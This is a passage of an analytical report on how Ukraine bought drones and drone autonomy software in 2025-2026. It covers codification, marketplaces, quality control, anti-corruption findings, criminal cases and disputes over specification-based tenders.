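The "2 to 4 times" figure is for the UB60D, an 8-inch drone with TFL-1 that received its code in April 2026. It comes from the press service of the drone's maker, Ukrainian Armor, quoted in Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*. Smith's *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (2026) also attributes it to the companies. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If ordinary drones hit 20% of the time, the new ones would hit 40–80% of the time, but with a 30% baseline the top of the range would be an impossible 120%.

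Auterion, a US-German software company, had already sent Ukraine thousands of its Skynode guidance kits when it won a $50 million Pentagon contract in 2025 for 33,000 more, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* confirms that Ukrainian drones were using the software in combat before the contract. The contract works out at about $1,500 per kit, at least 15 times the price of a TFL-1 module, though it may pay for more than hardware.

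In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian maker Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with a newer version, Skynode S. The German government is paying, and the companies fit the module in Germany, according to *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). The order is large for guided drones but equals only about a week of Ukraine's total FPV production at the 2025 rate. Because foreign governments paid for both batches, Skynode provides little evidence about whether Ukraine's buying reforms worked.

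Swarmer said in the announcement of its planned stock-market listing that its software was first used in combat in April 2024. That was before direct funding and the marketplace began. Its main customers are drone makers, so the state mostly buys the software as part of their drones. The 2023 rules may have helped indirectly by giving those makers a bigger market.

Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that the company's software had been used in more than 70,000 operations and had cut crews from nine people to three. A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) gave the number as over 82,000. But in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*, an officer whose unit used the system said it had done so just over 100 times, usually with three drones. It would take hundreds of such units to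 reach 82,000, so the company's total probably includes many flights that were not swarm attacks.

Kupriienko says that one operator could control 20 or more drones but that operators control fewer in practice, mainly because people have to prepare each drone for launch. Faster purchasing would not remove that limit.

The ZIRKA interceptor recognises Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, from up to a kilometre away. The operator confirms the target, and the drone follows it while the operator controls the speed. Its maker, NOCTIS, finished combat tests in autumn 2025, got a code by May 2026 and was selling the drone on both marketplaces in August for UAH 77,220, according to dev.ua's *A new interceptor drone has appeared on DOT-Chain Defence and Brave1 Market* (2026). At least five months passed between the tests and service, and up to three more before the drone appeared on the marketplaces,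 none of which is included in the eight-day delivery figure.

These are all products that somebody thought worth reporting. Software that failed its first trials, or whose maker ran out of money while waiting for a code, would be much harder to find.

### Buying products that have no code yet

If combat testing comes before approval, the rules for buying unapproved products matter more than the speed of the marketplace. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in April 2026 that no procedure had let the ministry buy innovations for troops to test, and that such innovations had reached units "unsystematically", as quoted in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the procurement of innovative technologies*. A narrower route had existed since October 2025, when the government let NEXT, an experimental unit within Brave1, buy technology for field trials outside standard tenders,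 according to Resilience Media's *Ukraine Lets NEXT Procure Innovative Tech Faster Under 2022 Martial Law Rules* (2025).

Resolution No. 489 of 10 April 2026 gave the ministry itself that power, and Fedorov said it covers software as well as weapons. According to Asters, the ministry collects problems from the forces and possible solutions from companies. It decides what to buy, how many and for which units, and can choose products with or without a code. After the product has been used in combat, the units' side reports on whether it does what the maker declared, whether it helps with the original problem, and whether the forces should adopt and codify it. The report can include video, log files and intercepted radio traffic. The usual 25% cap on the maker's profit applies.

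This puts the steps in the order that TFL-1 and ZIRKA seem to have followed anyway, and it lets the state pay for the first batch. It also gives officials discretion that they could abuse. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) found that the draft did not include the grounds on which officials would choose a product. The ministry corrected this, according to NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026). The published accounts date from the scheme's first months and don't include the number of products the ministry has bought.

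The DPA can sign a contract for a product that is still going through codification, but with a condition that suspends the advance payment, РБК-Україна reported in October 2026. The advance presumably becomes due once the product has its code. Until then, a small developer has an order it can show to a bank or an investor, but has to find the money for parts elsewhere.

For products that do have a code, DOT-Chain Defence had about 1,300 items from nearly 300 makers by then. Units can buy drones with guidance there, including ZIRKA. The marketplace's drone builder is less useful for this because its options include a "flight stack" (the electronics that control the flight) but no guidance module, according to the list in Компьютерное Обозрение. A maker might offer guidance as one version of the flight stack, though nothing in the list confirms this. Units might also use Brave1 Market, which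 began letting them order drones built to their own specifications in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike drones*.

### Other reasons for the speed

Russian jamming is probably the biggest other reason for faster combat testing. It gives units an urgent reason to try terminal guidance whatever the buying rules are, and it changes faster than any purchasing procedure can respond. Unit workshops replace video transmitters, try other controllers and adapt to the jamming every week, as Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues describe in a study of Ukraine's component makers.

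The workshops also gained some freedom while Denys Shmyhal was defence minister. Previously, a unit needed permission from the Logistics Forces Command to rebuild a drone. Now its commander can approve the change with one document, and the unit can use any components it thinks necessary, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*. The reform's value for autonomy software seems underrated, since it should let a brigade fit a $50–100 module to drones it already has.

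Private money also came early. The Fourth Law announced funding from European, American and Canadian investors in July 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*), two months before its codification announcement. Volunteers may have paid for some early batches, as they have for many Ukrainian drones, but none of the four makers' published histories mentions this.

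The role of Brave1 is harder to judge. Savchii and colleagues found its grants effective at the early stages of production. But according to The Odessa Journal, Swarmer joined Brave1 only in August 2024, four months after its software was first used in combat. Brave1 may have helped the company grow, but it did not get the software into combat. Resolution No. 829 of 24 June 2026 has since widened this kind of state support by providing for grants that use foreign money and for trials of foreign technologies.

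### Does approval test for target errors?

Codification checks that a drone matches its maker's description, and the ministry's guide has no rule for software. Azhnyuk's account suggests that officials examine autonomy more closely than that, but he did not say what the tests measured. A week at a range could show that a drone stays locked on a moving truck without showing what it does when a civilian car passes in front.

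The combat reports under Resolution No. 489 have a similar gap. Video and logs could show a strike on the wrong target, but none of the three questions covers such strikes. Officials have mostly talked about effectiveness. Fedorov said he aimed to give troops only proven equipment, by which he meant drones that work and hit targets.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) mentions critics' worries about systems that make their own decisions affecting soldiers and civilians. It also mentions practical concerns. Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network, and they cost more than ordinary drones. The higher price would count against them in a tender decided on price.

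Kupriienko told dev.ua in October 2025 that Swarmer did not yet use automatic target recognition: "We still have to get to it". He believes that units and their planners should distinguish friend from foe, not an AI system on a drone. That is a sensible policy, but it is only one developer's, and no published approval rule requires it.

Another developer, The Fourth Law, plans to go further. It sells a module that detects Shaheds for interceptor pilots, who then choose how to approach them. The company says it will add an "automatic strike-decision mechanism", according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. This update could take the final decision away from the pilot, possibly without any new tests. The risk to civilians is lower when the target is an uncrewed drone, but Ukraine's own drones fly in the same sky and could be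 hit by mistake.

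## What went wrong with quality, oversight and corruption, and do tenders help?

Codification covers only the samples that the maker tested, but the maker must then build thousands of drones the same way. In 2025 and 2026 the state gave up most of its own checks on these later batches. During those years, anti-corruption bodies examined how officials choose drones and suppliers, and the ministry began replacing orders for named models with tenders.

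### Quality after approval

Manufacturers now certify their own tactical drones, a job previously done by a state inspector who neither sold the drones nor urgently needed them. The change also removed the queue for inspection, which matters when factories produce thousands of drones a day.

The remaining checks happen at delivery. If 15 of 100 drones fail to take off, a brigade has some leverage on DOT-Chain Defence, where the DPA pays only after the brigade signs the acceptance certificate. It has less under a central contract, because the maker may already have received an advance.

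A fibre-optic drone unwinds its cable as it flies, so a short test near the launch site will not reveal a weak stretch ten kilometres along the reel. When the cable breaks, the crew loses the drone and may not know whether a bad reel or a snag on a tree caused the break.

NAUDI, an association of Ukrainian defence manufacturers, warned in September 2026 that the state risked buying poor-quality fibre-optic drones. The DPA replied that codification checks the quality of the fibre, LB.ua reported. But that check covers at most the reel in the approved sample. A maker that switches to a worse cable is supposed to codify the drone again, but without an inspector the rule depends largely on the maker reporting itself.

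Drone makers had a strong reason to economise on fibre-optic cable in 2026. A global shortage raised its price five- to sevenfold, and fibre-optic FPV drones doubled in price on Brave1 Market, according to StateWatch's April review of the DPA's purchases. Euromaidan Press reports in *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* that the ministry changed how it bought these drones because the price spikes put existing contracts at risk.

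Courts have punished some suppliers, though it is much easier to prove that drones are missing than that they were badly made. In November 2026 Regionews.UA reported a penalty of more than UAH 5 million for companies that broke a contract to supply drones to the armed forces. Багнет's *Дрони для фронту залишилися на папері* ("Drones for the front stayed on paper"), which may describe the same rulings, reports that courts found breaches of defence contracts and imposed penalties in the millions.

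Complaints from soldiers are common but hard to tally. Some, such as the 2025 complaints about unusable radio frequencies, suggest bad planning more than bad manufacturing, since a drone can meet its specifications and still use a frequency that the enemy jams. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer whose foundation supplies drones to the army, reported soldiers' complaints about components and frequencies in FPV drones made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry. *Dispute flares around drone tender* notes that nothing published independently confirms these complaints. Without defect rates per batch from before and after the inspectors left, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether quality fell.

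### What the anti-corruption agency found

Corruption can start well before delivery, when officials decide what the army needs. In late 2025 NACP, the anti-corruption agency that reviewed the draft rules on buying innovations, presented a study of drone and electronic warfare purchases. According to NACP's summary (2026), officials had too much discretion in defining needs, did not properly consider how products performed in battle, and often listed the drones they needed by product name.

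The last practice carries the most obvious risk. If the official list contains "500 of model X", the maker of X has no competitor, and the DPA can only negotiate the price. A company then gains more from persuading the person who writes the list than from building a cheaper drone.

NACP recommended that the ministry justify its lists with data and collect feedback from units through DOT-Chain, the Delta battlefield system and similar tools. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, signed an order to base drone requirements on battlefield data and proven effectiveness. NACP said the new approach matched its advice, and described it as defining needs by technical specifications and spending most of the money on proven drones.

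Those two aims partly conflict. Any drone that meets the specifications can qualify, including a new one, but combat data exist only for drones that units already fly. A ministry that relies heavily on combat data will reduce lobbying by makers of untested drones, but it will also protect last year's biggest sellers.

NACP had raised a narrower problem around spring 2025, when it reviewed a draft government resolution on changing drone contracts after signature. The draft did not regulate how the parties could change essential terms or define the state customer's role, according to UNN's *NACP has identified corruption risks in draft government resolutions*. A company could therefore win with a low price and then agree a higher one with a friendly official. The adopted rule's 20% limit on price increases reduces the potential damage, but someone still has to judge whether the technical reason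 for a change is genuine.

### Three criminal cases

The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates high-level corruption, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) takes its cases to court. They brought two of the cases below, while the Office of the Prosecutor General announced the case against the unit commander. All three cases are allegations, and none has a reported verdict.

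| Purchase | Buyer | Period | Control that allegedly failed | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavic and Matrice drones; loss of UAH 254 million | State Special Communications Service | September 2023 | Competition between bidders | Investigation completed, October 2026 |
| FPV drones and optics; over UAH 47 million | A military unit | 2024 | Receipt of the goods | Sent for trial, September 2026 |
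| FPV drones and electronic warfare systems | A military unit in the FPV contract, with local-government money involved in the scheme | 2024–2025 | Price checks | Four people detained, August 2025 |

In the largest case, investigators say officials of the communications service, a central state buyer, signed additional contracts for 3,400 Chinese-made DJI drones at 60–90% above market prices. They allegedly chose the winners in advance, and companies under the group's control posed as competitors. Економічна правда's *Збитки у справі про закупівлю дронів Держспецзв'язком зросли майже втричі* (2026) reports that NABU first put the loss at UAH 90 million. By August 2026 it had raised the figure to 254 million and named a fifth suspect. Радіо Свобода's *НАБУ і САП завершили розслідування щодо розтрати 254 мільйонів гривень* puts the total at over 5,000 drones, so the case presumably covers more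 than the September contracts.

The pilot rules for Ukrainian-made drones already existed in September 2023, but these drones were Chinese, so the cap on makers' profits would not have applied to them. The marketplace and the direct funding of units came later.

In the second case, investigators accuse a former unit commander and others of taking more than UAH 47 million. Some of the drones never reached the unit, and suppliers delivered much cheaper sights than the unit had paid for, according to Поплюйко (2026), in *"Паперові" FPV-дрони на понад 47 млн грн*. The accused face up to 15 years in prison. The alleged scheme probably predates regular direct funding for brigades, since the acts date from 2024 and that funding began only in December of that year. But direct funding is open to the same abuse when one commander can influence the choice of supplier, the price and the acceptance of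 the goods.

DOT-Chain Defence would have made the second scheme harder, because the DPA signs the contract and pays. But the DPA relies on the unit to confirm that the drones arrived, so a dishonest unit and maker could still report a delivery that never happened. Flight records might expose them if someone compared the number of drones reported delivered with the number flown.

The third case became public in August 2025. According to glavnoe.in.ua's *Major Corruption Scheme Uncovered in Ukraine's Drone and Electronic Warfare Procurement*, the suspected group included a sitting member of parliament, a former head of the Luhansk regional administration, the head of a city administration, a National Guard unit commander and two people from a supplier. Investigators say 30% of the value of one electronic warfare contract was paid back to the group. A military unit also signed an FPV contract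 worth nearly UAH 10 million (about $250,000), which was allegedly overpriced by about $80,000, almost a third of its value.

This case overlaps with the reforms because the alleged scheme ran into 2025, after units had gained more freedom to buy. But local governments had funded military purchases before then, so the reforms did not create this route.

None of the three cases involves a DPA contract or a marketplace order. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence so far because investigations can take years. More than three years passed between the communications service's contracts and the end of the investigation. At that pace, an investigation into fraud from the marketplace's first months would finish in late 2028.

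### From named models to specifications

The DPA was already holding some tenders before the ministry changed its approach. In one week of April 2026, the agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 2.46 billion through Prozorro, using framework agreements that kept the suppliers' names secret. According to *Ukraine contracts drones worth UAH 2.46 billion through tenders*, the tenders covered 14,125 drones and saved UAH 103.84 million, which is about 4%.

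In June the DPA announced a tender for heavy bombers and "mid-strike" drones, which hit targets well behind the front. StateWatch called it the first drone purchase on this scale to use a competitive procedure based on technical specifications. The DPA planned to buy tens of thousands of drones from two to four suppliers of each type, and no company could take more than half of the order. The main requirements included reliable long-range communications, according to Delo.ua's *Україна вперше проведе конкурентний тендер на десятки тисяч ударних дронів* (2026). Only verified manufacturers could take part, and the tender used a closed format to protect information about defence companies.

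Fedorov gave a much larger estimate of savings on 16 July, shortly before he left the ministry. He said that 59 companies had entered a tender for 160,000 long-range drones, that this had cut the price by 20–30%, and that drone tenders had saved billions of dollars. Економічна правда's *Федоров розповів, як Міноборони зекономило мільярди доларів на відкритих тендерах* (2026) quotes him applying a 20% saving to a drone budget of over $20 billion.

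That calculation gives $4 billion, but only if the whole budget goes through tenders that do as well as this one, and the DPA was still buying many drones in other ways. The budget figure is also about five times the UAH 178 billion that StateWatch counted for the four biggest state buyers in 2025, a gap that needs explaining. Fedorov did not say what he compared the new prices with. A cut of 20–30% is a real saving if measured against last year's contract price, but may save nothing if measured against a generous official estimate. With 59 bidders, some fall in price is very plausible, but the "billions" look more like a projection than money already saved.

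The new method then caused its own delay, because the DPA could not announce tenders until the ministry approved specifications, which it did not do for months. Ihor Fedirko, head of the Ukrainian Council of Arms Manufacturers, warned in August that the pause could leave the army short of weapons in six months or sooner. The specifications were supposed to come from "competence centres". РБК-Україна's *У галузі заявляють про оборонні закупівлі поза Prozorro* reports that these had existed since February, but quotes an industry source who said that nobody had set them up.

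The ministry approved most of the specifications after a three-hour meeting with manufacturers, the first such meeting in nearly half a year. If Fedirko was right about production times, any shortage would appear mainly in the winter of 2026–27, so the rise in deliveries that the DPA reported in October does not show that he was wrong.

### The fibre-optic dispute

On 20 August 2026 the DPA emailed manufacturers an invitation to offer strike and reconnaissance-strike drones with fibre-optic control. The invitation covered 52 lots, and offers were due by 26 August. The next day the ministry announced that it was buying fibre-optic FPV drones to specifications for the first time. It said any manufacturer or supplier whose product met them could take part.

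General Cherry objected publicly on 31 August. It said it was preparing a complaint to NABU and asked the DPA to stop the purchase or move it to open bidding on Prozorro. It made four main points:

- The method was illegal, because Resolution No. 1275 contains a complete list of ways to buy and does not include emailing a limited group of companies.
- Four working days were too short, since the law on defence procurement requires at least six days.
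- The specifications left out speed, operating altitude and take-off weight but were so narrow elsewhere that perhaps only one company could meet them.
- The DPA asked for a letter about each company's ability to test its drones without explaining how it would judge the answer.

In a statement quoted in dev.ua's *"General Chereshnya" claims that AOZ tenders carry corruption risks*, the company concluded from this that the conditions "could have been determined for a specific manufacturer". It also argued that only a company that knew the requirements in advance could prepare the documents in time, according to Фокус's *FPV на оптоволокне и коррупция* (2026).

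The legal points are less clear than the company suggested. The period from 20 to 26 August has four working days but six calendar days, so the complaint about the deadline depends on which the law counts. Resolution No. 1275 also allows wartime buyers to skip ordinary tender procedures, which may weaken the argument about email. Even if the deadline was legal, four working days is very little time to prepare offers for a purchase this large.

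The missing characteristics weaken General Cherry's claim of tailoring, because a tender without a minimum speed admits more drones. The narrow requirements are the greater concern. A simple test is to count how many codified drones qualify for each lot, but neither the company nor the ministry has published such a count.

The limit on each supplier's share also makes favouritism less profitable. No company could win more than half of a lot, so a specification written for one maker would leave the other half without a supplier. The limit may not apply when only one bid is acceptable, because Ukrinform's *MoD diversifies procurement of UAVs, ground robotic systems, and ammo* describes the DPA as splitting orders when it has at least two acceptable bids. An industry source told РБК-Україна that the limit was a good idea but could let two big manufacturers agree to share the market.

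Sternenko accused General Cherry of trying to block the purchase of hundreds of thousands of drones through lawsuits and gossip on anonymous Telegram channels. He said soldiers, the General Staff, experts and manufacturers had helped write the specifications, which were stricter because the technology had improved. He added that Ukraine had agreed the purchase with European partners, so a delay could put future funding at risk. These are good reasons to settle the dispute quickly, but neither they nor his complaints about the quality of General Cherry's drones establish whether the DPA followed the rules.

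The ministry said in its defence that specifications open the market to more companies than named models do. That is generally true, but it does not explain the use of email. The DPA can protect manufacturers' names within Prozorro, and the industry source told РБК-Україна that it had already done so for earlier purchases of this kind, through a special module for closed framework agreements. Companies bidding by email do not get the system's electronic auction or, according to the same source, the right to appeal or ask for clarification under procurement law.

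Yurii Hudymenko, head of the ministry's Anti-Corruption Council, said there was no direct proof that officials had written tenders for particular companies. He reported a surge of complaints from manufacturers but said the conditions were gradually improving. His comments appeared on 28 August, three days before General Cherry published its complaint, so they do not settle it.

The dispute also went to court and then to appeal. LB.ua reported on 7 September that the purchase would go ahead, so neither court seems to have stopped it. Early reports of the dispute mentioned no NABU proceedings.

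On 21 October General Cherry accused the DPA of blocking four drone contracts, again called the procedure illegal and demanded open tenders, according to LB.ua. The public cannot check whether the August tender produced a fair result, because the winners, amounts and average prices in these tenders are secret.

Another industry source told РБК-Україна that one ministry writes the specifications, buys the drones, gives grants to developers, selects promising technologies and controls quality, so it is "buying from itself and checking itself". The source also complained that there were still no tenders for ground robots, deep-strike drones, several types of FPV drone or the munitions that drones carry.

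### Does the lowest price buy the best drones?

By October 2026 the ministry was moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on lowest price, according to LB.ua. On DOT-Chain Defence, by contrast, makers also compete on service and delivery speed, and units can choose a more expensive drone if they think it is worth it.

A low price can be misleading for a weapon that often misses. For example, if a drone costs UAH 40,000 and hits its target 40% of the time, each hit costs an average of UAH 100,000. If a tender cuts the price to UAH 30,000 but the cheaper drone hits only 30% of the time, each hit still costs UAH 100,000, and the crew has to fly more missions under fire to get the same result.

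Tenders can avoid this if the specifications cover what matters in combat and someone checks that the delivered drones meet them. Those checks look weak in Ukraine, since manufacturers certify their own drones. A company that has bid very low also has the strongest reason to use cheaper parts. Splitting each order between suppliers limits the army's losses if one of them delivers badly, but it does not help the DPA identify that supplier in advance.

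The marketplace, by contrast, lets a brigade that receives bad drones buy from someone else the next month, but the brand loyalty that Zhumadilov described keeps prices up. The DPA could combine the two methods by limiting tenders to drones with acceptable failure rates and then choosing on price. New models would need a separate route, such as a small trial order, to build up the record required to compete. The DPA would also have to test random drones from each delivery, because a company could otherwise earn its record with good drones and fill the large order with worse ones.
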